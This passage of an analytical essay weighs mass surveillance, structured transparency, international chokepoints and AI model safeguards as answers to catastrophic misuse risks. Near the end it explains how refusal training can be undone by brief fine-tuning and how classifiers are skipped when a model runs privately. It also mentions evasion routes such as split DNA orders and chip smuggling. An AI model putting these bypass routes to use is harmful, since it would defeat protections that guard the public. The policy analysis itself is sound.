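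The $140 figure is an assumption, and it allows only 1.6 cents for each hour of recording. Suppose AI software turns each second of video into 300 tokens, the units of data it processes, and a million tokens cost ten cents. Processing an hour of video would then cost about 11 cents, nearly seven times the budget. Falling prices could close that gap within a few years, and simpler software could discard most of the footage before the AI processes it.

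The officers who review the footage might cost more than the computers. The world would need about four million full-time officers if the software sent them one five-minute clip per person per month, and more than 120 million if it sent one per person per day. At $20,000 a year each, officers for the daily clips would cost about $300 a year per person watched, so the system is affordable only if the software rarely flags anything for review.

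### Eight thousand plotters among eight billion people

At Bostrom's figure of one person in a million, the apocalyptic residual is about 8,000 people. If the software flags all of them and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of everyone else, it raises about eight million false alarms, and only about one flagged person in a thousand is a real danger. This is an example of the base-rate problem, in which even an accurate test produces mostly false positives when its target is rare enough.

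Bostrom thinks that after the destruction of a few major cities, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every plotter. Even that standard allows only 800,000 false alarms, a rate of 0.01 per cent. He also mentions detaining anybody who seems to have more than a 1 per cent chance of attempting such an attack, which is nearly the same standard. To raise a person's probability from one in a million to 1 per cent, the evidence has to be about 10,000 times as common among plotters as among other people. Angry posts or an interest in pathogens are far weaker evidence than that.

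The real limit is probably stricter. If only a tenth of the 8,000 start preparing an attack in a given year, the hundred-to-one standard allows 80,000 false alarms a year, or 0.001 per cent of the world's population.

Continuous monitoring also gives the software many chances to make mistakes. If it assesses all eight billion people every day and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of them, it produces eight million false alarms a day. To keep false alarms below 800,000 a year, it would have to make fewer than one such mistake in every 3.65 million assessments.

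Even very accurate facial recognition can miss that target. London's Metropolitan Police reported that its live cameras scanned more than three million faces in the year to September 2025 and gave ten false alerts, or about three per million. Scanning everyone in the world once a day at that rate would produce about nine million false alerts a year. Matching a face to a list of wanted people is also much easier than recognising a plot.

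Follow-up checks make the problem far less severe. Suppose officers look into the original eight million alarms, clear 99 per cent of the innocent people and mistakenly clear 5 per cent of the plotters. That leaves 80,000 innocent people and 7,600 plotters, or about ten innocent people for every plotter. Bostrom's system also begins with a question instead of an arrest, and eight million brief questions a year is only one for every thousand people. The base-rate problem is therefore a strong argument against detaining people because a machine flagged them, but a weaker one against using machines to decide whom to question.

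This calculation assumes that the officers and the software make different mistakes. If the officers have only the same ambiguous clip as the software, both may wrongly judge a vaccine researcher guilty.

The officers in the example also let 400 plotters go. If each of those could destroy a city, or release a pathogen that kills billions, the system has failed. It would be hard to find out beforehand how many plotters a system would miss, because there are so few real ones to test it on. Testers would have to stage plots, and the system would have to catch about 3,000 in a row to show with 95 per cent confidence that it catches at least 99.9 per cent of them. Real plotters might also behave differently from the testers.

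Bostrom suggests a partial version in which only people on a long list of "individuals of heightened concern" wear tags. If the list held all 8,000 plotters and a hundred innocent people for each plotter, the tags would cost $113 million a year at his price. But picking the right 808,000 people out of eight billion takes a lot of information about everyone else.

### What AI changes and what plotters could still hide

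Before AI, watching a whole country took an enormous staff. In 1989, East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, employed about 91,000 people full time, or one for every 180 inhabitants, and had even more informants. The same ratio worldwide would require about 44 million employees. Software removes most of the need for these employees. *AI Snitches Get Glitches* (2026) argues that surveillance through AI agents is already cheap and simple to set up.

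Automation could also protect the people under surveillance, as Ben Garfinkel argued in a 2018 talk. Software can examine data so that no human needs to see it. Auditors can measure the error rate of one program much more easily than that of thousands of officers. Automation also makes it less likely that staff will spy on former partners, which apparently happened often enough at the US National Security Agency (NSA) to have a name, "LoveInt". But human officers sometimes refuse orders, and a government that replaces them with software loses that check.

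How well surveillance can prevent an attack depends on the weapon. Bostrom asks how long an attack takes to carry out, how visible the steps are, and whether they look different from things people should be free to do. If somebody can assemble a bomb in ten minutes and the police need fifteen to arrive, they will be too late even if they see it happening. Making a biological weapon takes longer, but much of the work needed to make a pathogen is also needed to study one. An authorised scientist, such as the FBI's suspect in the anthrax attacks of 2001, could do much of the preparation openly.

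Encryption would hide little from Bostrom's tags, which would record what people type and what appears on their screens. AI agents are harder to monitor because they don't wear tags, so the authorities would also have to watch the servers or rely on AI providers to track how people use their models. The officials who run the system would decide whether it covered their own weapons laboratories.

### How far states had gone by 2026

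No government is known to run anything close to the panopticon, but several of its parts are in use. Police in China's Xinjiang region have used software that combines data from cameras, checkpoints and phones to pick out suspects. Leaked official documents show that it flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. The authorities sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", meaning internment camps, and placed another 706 in criminal detention.

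In a week, the software flagged roughly 0.24 per cent of the area's population of about ten million, which is 24 times the share that the hundred-to-one standard would allow in total. The programme went ahead anyway, because false alarms deter a government only if it is unwilling to detain innocent people.

Democracies have gone less far. Since February 2025, the European Union has banned police from using live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions for cases such as terrorist threats and missing people. Stanford HAI's *Who Decides How America Uses AI in War* observes that the public probably understands "mass surveillance" much more broadly than US federal regulations define it. An official promise not to carry it out may therefore rule out less than people expect.

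Expertise is also becoming easier to get. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) found that ChatGPT helped plan several kinds of surveillance system, sometimes in response to a plain request. Running one across a country still takes money, equipment and access to official records, which a chatbot can't supply.

Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, remarks that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi knew about the average citizen. He is surprised at how little damage Apple, Google, Microsoft and the NSA seem to have done to individuals so far. The contrast with Xinjiang suggests that the harm depends less on the amount of data than on who holds it and what they are free to do with it, both of which can change faster than the surveillance equipment.

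### Building the system before the danger appears

Bostrom argues that governments may have to build a system for monitoring whole populations before they know they need it. A laboratory might publish a result one week, and a blogger might explain the next week how anyone could use it to cause mass destruction. In a bad case, the authorities would have only hours or days to respond, but a reliable system would take many years to build. Winning political support also takes time. Both superpowers accepted that nuclear war might destroy them, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. Officials might also face the problem Szilard had, of explaining a danger without spreading the knowledge that creates it.

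Bostrom therefore considers building the surveillance capacity in advance and leaving most of it unused. The objection is that every later government would inherit it. Bostrom quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who in 2013 imagined compulsory cameras in homes that officials could switch on only with a warrant. Officials might respect that rule for years, but the cameras would still be there if a panicked or malicious government wanted to use them. Bostrom calls this danger "turnkey totalitarianism". If the chance of such misuse were 1 per cent a year, the chance of it happening at least once in thirty years would be about 26 per cent.

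Bostrom replies that a careful surveillance project begun in calm times might forestall a cruder one begun in a crisis, and so lower the overall risk of tyranny. This is a good argument if a crisis is likely, but if none comes, the careful project will have created a new danger needlessly. He adds that protection from catastrophe might be worth even a higher risk of tyranny. Whether it is depends on how one weighs tyranny against catastrophe.

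A system on standby would also be unreliable when it was needed. Its operators could learn its true error rate only by using it on large numbers of people. They would have to either run it in peacetime, which defeats the purpose of standby, or switch on a largely untested system in an emergency.

Barnett and Scher want governments to prepare something narrower, an "Off Switch" that would let them shut down dangerous AI projects anywhere in the world. They concede that it could be abused for authoritarian ends and hope to reduce that risk through careful design and multilateral enforcement. Because the Off Switch would cover AI activity instead of daily life, a later tyrant would inherit much less power to monitor people.

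### Searching without looking

A police officer who opens a bag to look for a bomb sees everything else in it. With a perfectly accurate sniffer dog, the officer would learn only whether there was a bomb. Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, call this kind of arrangement structured transparency. Its designers decide in advance who may know what and when, and what they may do with it, then build a system that enforces those rules.

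Trask and colleagues describe three obstacles. Anyone who receives a copy of some data can reuse it for other purposes. Useful facts tend to come with irrelevant ones; for example, a video that places a suspect at a crime scene also shows everyone else who was there. Appointing an overseer to prevent abuse adds another person who could abuse the data.

Cryptography can reduce all three problems. In secure multiparty computation, several computers calculate a result together without any of them having access to the full data. Suppose a tax office wants to check that a seller and a buyer reported the same price for a deal. The seller splits its figure of 100 into random parts, say 731, −402 and −229, and sends one to each of three servers. The buyer does the same with its figure. Each server subtracts the buyer's part from the seller's and publishes the difference. If the three differences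 add up to zero, the reports match. The price stays hidden from every server as long as the servers don't pool their parts.

Garfinkel said in 2018 that he believed the Estonian government had used a method of this kind to find tax fraud. He also gives the example of police who want to know whose phone was near all three of a series of bank robberies. They would normally collect tens of thousands of people's records, but a protocol published in 2014 would give them only the names that appear in all three sets of records, perhaps one or two.

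These searches work because the police can say exactly what they are looking for. Nobody can write such a rule for every possible plot. Eric Drexler, who proposed the name "structured transparency", offers a design for this harder problem in *Security without Dystopia* (2024):

1. An AI works inside a sealed computer system with access to rich sources of data.
2. It can follow any clue, but it can report only specific signs of a threat.
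3. Investigators may then ask a limited number of questions about that case.
4. Strong evidence of a serious threat unlocks more data, much as a subpoena does.

A limit on the number of questions investigators can ask makes it impossible for them to watch everyone. If they could open at most 800,000 files a year, they could look at no more than one person in 10,000 worldwide. But the public would have to trust that the seal holds, that the AI reports honestly and that nobody secretly raises the limit. Banks, census offices and health services already use some of these controls. The complete design is only a sketch, and Drexler expects complexity, reliability and trust to become harder problems as such systems grow.

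One safeguard is to divide control of the data among several people. Suppose five people hold keys, all five must agree to unlock the data, and each has a 10 per cent chance of giving in to an abusive demand. If they decide independently, the chance that all five give in is one in 100,000. But if each has a 95 per cent chance of agreeing promptly in a real emergency, there is a 23 per cent chance that at least one delays access. Requiring only three of the five to agree reduces the chance of a harmful delay to about 0.1 per cent but raises the chance of abuse to about 0.9 per cent. Neither arrangement helps if one government appoints all five, because their decisions would not be independent.

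Cost is another obstacle. Trask and colleagues note that homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data it can't read, takes a lot of computation even for fairly simple tasks. If computing made up most of the panopticon's cost and encryption made that computing ten times as expensive, the total would approach a tenth of world GDP.

A dog trained to smell explosives can't find banned books, but a government could update its software to search for dissidents instead of bomb-makers. Encryption would then protect the dissidents' data from everyone except that government. Trask and colleagues accept that their tools are morally neutral and ask for whom an "ideal" flow of information is ideal. In *You Still See Me*, Yew, Qin and Venkatasubramanian (2024) go further and argue that privacy-preserving methods can help surveillance grow by making it look legally acceptable.

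Structured transparency therefore makes abuse harder, but only a version that searched particular records, and not everyone's daily life, could pass the surveillance test.

### Provable benefits and erasable memories

Nielsen asks whether a surveillance system could suppress catastrophic risks while guaranteeing at least today's freedoms, a goal he calls "provably beneficial surveillance". He uses "provable" to mean very strong guarantees, with mathematical proofs where possible and practical safeguards elsewhere. He thinks this may be more promising than trying to prove that AI is safe, because irresponsible people could still build dangerous AI even if responsible people built safe AI.

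He thinks surveillance could be done better because past surveillance served the regime and usually had little outside oversight or competition. He takes some hope from the messaging app Signal, whose designers put users first. But he hasn't worked out a design, so nobody can yet say who would see what or whom the public would have to trust. He also sees an advantage in surveillance being more naturally a monopoly than computing is. A monopoly would help a benevolent authority cover everyone, but a tyrant would want one too.

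Another idea is to have a copy of an AI do the inspecting and then delete that copy, since a human inspector can't forget what he has seen. The AI would read everything and answer one agreed question, and people would see only the answer. They would have to trust that nobody had tampered with the AI, that no other copy survived and that the answer contained no hidden message. Proving to a suspicious rival that no copy remains is much harder than deleting data, which is routine, and no inspector of this kind is known to be in regular use.

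Restricting a surveillance system's answer to yes or no limits what can leak about one person, but it protects a whole population less. One answer for each of eight billion people fits in a one-gigabyte file, which could hold a complete list of dissidents. The method is better suited to a single laboratory or data center, where the owner and the inspector can agree on the question beforehand and the answer concerns only that site.

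## Policing dangerous technology across borders

An inspector can check a laboratory or a data center only if the government there allows it. Suppose people start 1,000 plots a year, spread evenly over the world's population. If states with 99 per cent of the population stop 99.9 per cent of the plots there, about one plot a year gets through. If the states with the other 1 per cent stop none, ten more get through. Those states then account for about 90 per cent of the remaining danger, and their share would grow if plotters moved there to avoid controls.

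How much a state's failure to police a weapon matters to other countries depends on the weapon. A state that failed to police small bombs would mostly endanger itself and its neighbours. If one release of a pathogen could kill billions, Bostrom argues, it would be unacceptable for even a single state to opt out of controls. He compares an otherwise well-governed country that refuses controls because its constitution protects privacy to a failed state that shelters pirates.

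### Who could make every state comply

A treaty body gets its powers from the states that join it. A coalition of leading states could instead withhold something that other countries need, such as advanced chips, until they accept its rules. A single dominant power could impose rules by force.

If leads in AI are small, no country can use AI to dominate the others. Barnett and Scher describe a "US National Project", in which the American government races to build advanced AI and then takes control of its development worldwide. The government would have to stay ahead of other countries, keep the technology from terrorists, avoid a war, and turn better AI into a decisive advantage over everyone else. With a lead of a few months, it would probably fail at the last step, and Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high.

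Members of a coalition don't need a lead in AI models if they control the supplies needed to build them. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of those chips, though neither the Netherlands nor Taiwan has a leading AI developer. The coalition loses this leverage over any state that learns to make the supplies itself.

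A treaty body doesn't need a lead of its own. Small leads give everyone more reason to call off the race, because nobody can be confident of winning it, but they also let a cheater get ahead sooner. If all sides agree to stop while one is three months ahead, a rival that secretly continues can overtake it in little more than three months, so inspectors have to discover the violation within that time. Negotiations take longer than that, and Bostrom warns that by the time one reluctant country is ready to join, another may have changed its mind.

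States might also restrain one another without an enforcer, by threatening to sabotage any project that gets too far ahead. Barnett and Scher point out that this threat requires an awkward level of security, strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model but weak enough for rival governments to see the project and sabotage it.

### Checking inputs instead of people

If nobody can make a weapon without a particular input, the authorities can watch sales of the input and leave most people alone. This works best when the input has few suppliers and few innocent buyers. None of the three main candidates fits that description perfectly.

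| Chokepoint | Who supplies it | What suppliers or inspectors check | What an evader needs | What weakens the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA synthesis | Specialist companies and makers of benchtop machines | The sequence and the customer | A supplier that doesn't screen, an older machine, or a sequence the software misses | Cheaper machines and AI-designed sequences |
| Specialized laboratories | Universities, companies and governments | Staff, experiments and stored pathogens | A private workspace, equipment and skill | Cheaper equipment and automation |
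| Advanced chips and data centers | A few chip designers, TSMC and large cloud companies | The buyer, the destination and the amount of computing | Smuggled, rented or home-made chips, or a copy of a finished model | Better algorithms and published models |

### DNA synthesis orders

Scientists usually order DNA online. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, writing as an executive at a supplier, describes the usual check. The company compares the order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a worrying match, it investigates the customer, the institution and the planned use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Many suppliers do this voluntarily. Screening costs money, delays orders and sometimes means refusing a sale, so a company that skips it can take business from companies that screen.

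The US government issued voluntary guidance on nucleic acid screening in 2010 and revised it in 2023. An executive order then made screening a condition of federal funding. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026), another order in mid-2025 overrode that requirement and left the rules uncertain.

On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a replacement. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, a commentary from a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, explains the main rules:

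- Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers from certified suppliers.
- Suppliers must verify their customers, screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code), and keep records for at least eight years.
- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening software by trying to defeat it.
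- A new benchtop machine, which prints DNA inside the buyer's own laboratory, must refuse any job that approved software hasn't authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use.

Violators can lose their funding immediately and be barred from further funding for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against a whole university. The policy takes full effect only in October 2027, and NIST's part of the work depends on Congress funding it.

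The largest gap is that private laboratories, companies and individuals who take no federal money are exempt. A supplier that serves only them has little reason to pay for screening. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports further criticisms from American scientists. Kevin Esvelt of MIT worries that somebody could split an order among several companies, keeping each piece too short to need screening, and then join the pieces. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that the policy doesn't cover benchtop machines already in use, and that people can alter DNA without synthesizing it from scratch. Both still consider screening worthwhile.

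Partial coverage works much better against careless attackers than careful ones. If certified suppliers filled 95 per cent of all orders, nearly every attacker who chose a supplier at random would order from one of them, but an attacker who knew which companies don't screen would go straight to one of those.

Congress could close the domestic gap. A Senate bill introduced on 29 January 2026 would require all gene synthesis providers to screen both orders and customers (Mondaq, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*), and the House has its own bill. In June, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined American DNA manufacturers in asking for such a law (FAI, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, 2026). Responsible suppliers would gain from a rule that also bound their cheaper competitors.

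Gaps in screening abroad are harder to close. According to ARI (2026), an advocacy group, the European Commission included gene synthesis screening in its proposed biotechnology law, which was still early in the legislative process in mid-2026 (Mondaq, *Bridging The Gap*). Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, discusses efforts in Britain and New Zealand and suggests that screening could spread without a treaty if suppliers had to do it to sell in the United States. The Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* predicts that this would reach Chinese companies too. Such a rule would be a mild form of coalition enforcement, because foreign companies could choose whether to sell in the American market. It would not affect companies that sell only at home.

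Gammack warns that software that looks for known pathogens may miss a sequence that AI has redesigned to look different while keeping its dangerous function. Better software might check a sequence's function instead of its resemblance to known pathogens, but suppliers would need to keep improving it as the design tools improved.

### Specialized laboratories

Governments can license laboratories, check staff backgrounds and require approval for particular experiments. In July 2026, the Trump administration issued a new policy on high-risk biological research. According to Jay Bhattacharya, the director of the National Institutes of Health, quoted in Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), the policy treats some research as too risky to pursue and holds researchers, institutions and funders accountable for reporting the risks of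 the rest. Such rules mainly restrain people who work in known institutions, which is useful because the FBI's suspect in the 2001 anthrax attacks worked in one.

Only a few dozen laboratories in the world have the highest level of biological containment, and they are easy to recognise. Secret laboratories are much harder to police, because containment protects the staff and the neighbours, and an attacker who doesn't care about either can work without it. In 2022, a city official in Reedley, California, discovered an unlicensed laboratory after noticing a garden hose sticking out of a supposedly empty building. Homeland Security News Wire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* argues that American authorities have depended on this kind of luck, and adds that border agents may seize suspicious biological material but have no standard procedure for identifying it.

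Automation could make control easier if most researchers sent their experiments to a few large robotic laboratories, because the operators could screen requests as DNA suppliers screen orders. But if the robots became cheap enough to own, control would be harder, because each robot would be another private laboratory. Governments have begun to treat the equipment as strategic. National Law Review's *Treasury Proposes to Include Biotechnology as Prohibited Technology under COINS Act* describes a proposed US rule of October 2026 that would restrict American investment in certain foreign companies working on laboratory automation or biological manufacturing equipment, though it wouldn't stop anyone from buying a machine.

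### Chips and data centers

Code and finished models are easy to copy, but chips are physical objects. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons why governments can control chips. Sellers can refuse to supply them, and a few companies dominate the key steps of their production. Large data centers use so much power and equipment that they are hard to hide, and computing power can be measured.

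The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In January 2026, it loosened the rules for chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200. Officials now review each application for those chips individually instead of presuming refusal, and a seller may send China no more than half as much as it supplies to American customers. Later that year, the government tightened its rules on renting chips in other Asian countries. These controls mostly determine which countries get computing power and do little to govern what a permitted buyer trains.

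Smugglers have moved chips on a large scale. In December 2025, the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. At about $30,000 each, that would be roughly 5,000 chips.

Tracking the chips would make smuggling harder. As of early 2026, American rules did not require exported chips to report their location, although a bill introduced in 2025, the Chip Security Act, would have done so. Nvidia has built optional tracking software for its customers. One tracking method measures how quickly a chip answers a message from a server in a known place. A signal in a fiber-optic cable covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of location, since network delays can cause it, and a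 chip that stops replying may be broken.

### Why a limit on training compute doesn't last

A government that can count chips can also limit training runs, for example by requiring approval for any run above a certain number of operations. The European Union already presumes that a general-purpose model is especially risky if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and it imposes extra duties on the developers of such models.

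Policing gets harder over time because the same ability needs less computing every year. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months, which is nearly a threefold drop each year. Suppose a dangerous ability first takes 10²⁶ operations to train, and the requirement then falls threefold a year. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, training such a model in 90 days takes about 32,000 chips at first and about 130 chips five years later.

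| Years after the ability first appears | Operations needed | Chips needed for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 32,000 |
| 2.1 | 10²⁵ | 3,200 |
| 4.2 | 10²⁴ | 320 |
| 6.3 | 10²³ | 32 |

Inspectors can use satellites and electricity bills to find 32,000 chips, but 32 would fit in a cupboard. Suppose an ability needs *C* operations today, the limit is *K*, and the requirement falls by a factor of *g* a year. The limit stops working after log(*C*/*K*)/log(*g*) years. If *g* is about 3, each factor of ten between the ability and the limit adds about two years. Better chips do not change the number of operations needed, but they reduce the number of chips needed, which makes the chips harder for inspectors to find.

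Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 nearly matched GPT-5 while using too little computing to cross the European threshold. Regulators could keep lowering the threshold, but each reduction would bring more harmless projects under inspection, until regulators were policing ordinary computers. Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving small-scale computing alone, partly to protect privacy, but warn that some specialised models may be dangerous despite needing little computing.

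A strict limit on computing might slow the algorithmic progress that weakens it, if researchers need large experiments to find better algorithms. If algorithms became 1.5 times as efficient each year instead of 3 times, the computing needed for a given capability would take almost six years to fall by a factor of ten. Nobody knows how much algorithmic progress depends on large experiments, and AI systems that do research might make similar progress with much less computing.

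A limit on training also doesn't affect models whose parameters are already public. It can allow time to build defenses only if it takes effect before anyone trains and publishes the dangerous model.

### The Baruch Plan

Governments tried to put a dangerous technology under world control soon after the first atomic bombs. On 14 June 1946, the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities, starting with uranium mining. It would license harmless uses and inspect every country. No state would be able to use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for breaking the rules. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

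The plan drew on an American report, written mainly by scientists and industrialists who doubted that inspectors could police nuclear plants owned by rival states, because they would have to judge what each plant was really for. If only the international authority could run such plants, any national plant would be a violation, whatever its purpose. By the same reasoning, a ban on private data centers above a certain size would be easier to verify than a rule about what AI their owners train in them.

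The Soviet Union proposed the reverse order, in which states would first ban the bomb and destroy their stocks, and then discuss controls. It also refused to give up its veto and objected to the inspections. On 30 December 1946, the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet agreement.

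Historians still disagree about whether either side wanted a deal enough to make one, but the order of the steps was an obstacle either way. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its bomb project while the Americans still had their weapons. The Soviet plan required the Americans to give up their advantage before anyone could check for cheating. A smaller lead makes a deal easier, because the leader gives up less and the follower has less to fear during the transition. However, the Soviets were already working on a bomb, and a country that expects to catch up soon has less reason to accept controls.

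### What the nuclear inspectors can and cannot do

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, has much weaker powers than Baruch wanted. States own their nuclear plants. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, members without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material and let the agency check it. Inspectors measure the material, compare it with the records, and install seals and cameras.

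The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a first bomb. It aims to detect the loss of that much separated plutonium within a month, because a state could quickly turn it into a weapon. For material that needs much more processing, it aims to detect a loss within a year.

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency can miss what a state doesn't declare. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had run a secret bomb program, partly at a site they had been visiting regularly. The agency then created an additional agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places, but states choose whether to accept it. The agency cannot force its way in or punish anyone. It reports violations to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002, announced its withdrawal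 from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

Far fewer states have nuclear weapons than many people feared in the 1960s. Inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) are only part of the reason, since alliances, threats and the difficulty of making fissile material also helped. The IAEA fits within a benign strategy because states join it by choice. Its approach works for a danger in which one undetected violator is bad but survivable, but would be inadequate where one violator could kill billions.

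### Resolution 1540

The IAEA deals mainly with states. In 2004, after the exposure of the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan's international black market in nuclear technology, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 to address private groups. The resolution requires every state to secure materials related to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, control its borders and exports, and outlaw attempts by private groups to acquire such weapons. It binds all UN members, including those that never signed the relevant treaties.

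The resolution is the closest existing precedent for making each state police its own territory, but its enforcement is weak. A committee collects reports and helps states find assistance, but it has no inspectors and cannot impose penalties. States can pass a law and never apply it, and many poorer ones lack trained customs officers or laboratories. The resolution also lets each government decide which measures are "appropriate" and "effective". It could serve as a model for a worldwide duty to screen DNA orders, but somebody would still have to test whether the screening worked.

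### Why plutonium is easier to police

Nuclear inspectors benefit from the physical properties of bomb material, which takes large plants to produce, gives off radiation, and has few civilian uses in its most dangerous forms. It also doesn't reproduce, so if a thief takes 8 kilograms of plutonium, an inventory can reveal the loss. Someone who copies an AI model leaves the original in place, so nothing is missing. A biologist can grow a large culture from a sample too small for anyone to notice it was gone.

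Biology has no equivalent of the IAEA. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the weapons but does not provide for routine inspections. Negotiators worked on an inspection system for years, until the United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that the proposed visits would not catch cheats and would expose commercial and defense secrets. The same equipment can serve vaccine research and weapons work, so inspectors might learn a company's secrets and still be unable to tell whether it intends to make weapons.

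Chips resemble plutonium more than software or microbes do, because they are physical, hard to make and countable. But companies sell them by the million for legitimate work, and the number needed for a dangerous result keeps falling. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb has changed little since 1945, so inspectors can build a lasting system around a fixed quantity, whereas inspectors of computing would have to revise their system every year.

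### A narrow power in permanent hands

A body strong enough to enforce such rules everywhere could itself become dangerous. Bostrom lists common fears about world government. If a harmful ideology or interest group captured it, it might never permit the experiments that could show people a better way to live. It might also seem remote and illegitimate to the people under it, or drift from the public interest.

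He replies that the vulnerable world hypothesis supports only an authority with narrow powers. The authority would have to prevent wars between great powers, stop arms races in weapons of mass destruction and regulate technologies that could devastate civilization, but it could leave other matters to states. Inside each country, policing would have to suppress only acts that a very large majority strongly opposes.

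A narrow task can require broad power, though. To stop a nuclear-armed state from running a forbidden project, an authority would have to be able to defeat or frighten that state, and it could then use that power in other disputes. Bostrom mentions that a world institution might keep nuclear weapons of its own, so that nobody could defy it by secretly building a few. His reply is more convincing for a body that works only through chokepoints. Such a body could damage a country's economy by withholding chips or halting DNA sales, but it couldn't arrest anyone or occupy territory.

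Even a small annual risk that somebody captures the authority becomes large if the authority is permanent. At 0.5 per cent a year, the chance of capture within a century is about 39 per cent. Barnett and Scher favor an internationally coordinated halt to dangerous AI development. They rate the risk that a halt would lock in a bad regime as medium, compared with high for an American project to dominate AI. They also think the halt might have to last for decades.

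An expiry date would limit the damage that a global authority over AI or biology could do if it were captured. The committee that oversees Resolution 1540 already has one, since its mandate ends unless the Security Council renews it. If the authority had to win such a vote every ten years, its members could let it lapse. But any state with a veto could also end the authority while the danger remained, or demand concessions for renewing it.

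## Building safeguards into AI models instead of watching users

If AI models refused to help with mass destruction, nobody would need to watch the people who use them, and no world authority would have to make every state do the watching. A model safeguard is a measure in an AI model, or in the service that runs it, that stops it from helping with dangerous tasks. For safeguards to take the place of surveillance, four things must hold:

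1. Attackers need help from AI.
2. Every model able to give that help has a safeguard.
3. Nobody can remove the safeguard.
4. The safeguard can tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

The share of attacks that safeguards stop is the product of four figures, so shortfalls compound. Suppose that 80 per cent of the attacks that would otherwise succeed depend on AI, that 95 per cent of those use a model with safeguards, that the safeguards stay in place 90 per cent of the time, and that they detect 90 per cent of harmful requests. The safeguards then stop about 62 per cent of the attacks (0.8 × 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9). If the four figures were equal, each would have to be about 97 per cent to stop 90 per cent of the attacks, and about 99.975 per cent to stop 99.9 per cent.

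Safeguards in AI models can remove only the danger that AI adds. If AI raises the number of people who could make a weapon from 1,000 to 100,000, perfect safeguards bring it back down to 1,000. The FBI's suspect in the 2001 anthrax attacks would have been among those 1,000.

In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judges that the underlying model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but that it can't replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic admits to some uncertainty, but if this judgment is right, safeguards matter most at present against people with a little training who want to copy an existing weapon.

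### Refusals and classifiers

Developers first train a model on a huge amount of text, then train it further on examples of good responses, including refusals of dangerous requests. They can also make a model stricter with some users. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of risky requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk.

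This kind of training changes how the model responds but leaves most of its knowledge intact. Anyone with the parameters can train the model further, and a few hundred steps have usually been enough to undo such safeguards.

A classifier is a separate program that checks the traffic to and from a model. Anthropic uses two stages to catch hacking requests to Fable 5.1. The first is a probe, a simple detector that reads the model's internal activity. It screens all traffic and passes on whatever looks related to cybersecurity to a second language model, which checks it again. The two results together determine whether the exchange is blocked. This arrangement saves compute because the second model uses much more of it than the probe. If the probe passes on 2 per cent of traffic, the second model does a fiftieth of the work it would do if it checked everything.

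On most of Anthropic's interfaces, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answers the requests that Fable 5.1's safeguards block. Fable 5.1 is therefore about as useful for hacking as Opus 4.8, although the underlying model is much better at it.

Developers can correct a classifier the day after they discover a mistake. But classifiers run on the developer's servers, so a person who runs the model on a private computer can leave them out.

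### Models that never learned the dangerous material

Developers can also keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by removing it from the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether this protection lasts when somebody else has the model's parameters. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text.

Their filter works in two steps:

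1. A program searches each document for words on a list of terms taken from papers on dangerous biology. More than 90 per cent of documents contain too few of these terms to need checking and go straight into the training data.
2. A small classifier, trained on examples labeled by experts, reads the rest and rejects those that are really about the dangerous subject.

The strictest version skips the second step and removes every document the word search flags, about 8 per cent of the total. Filtering with both steps took less than 1 per cent as much computing as training.

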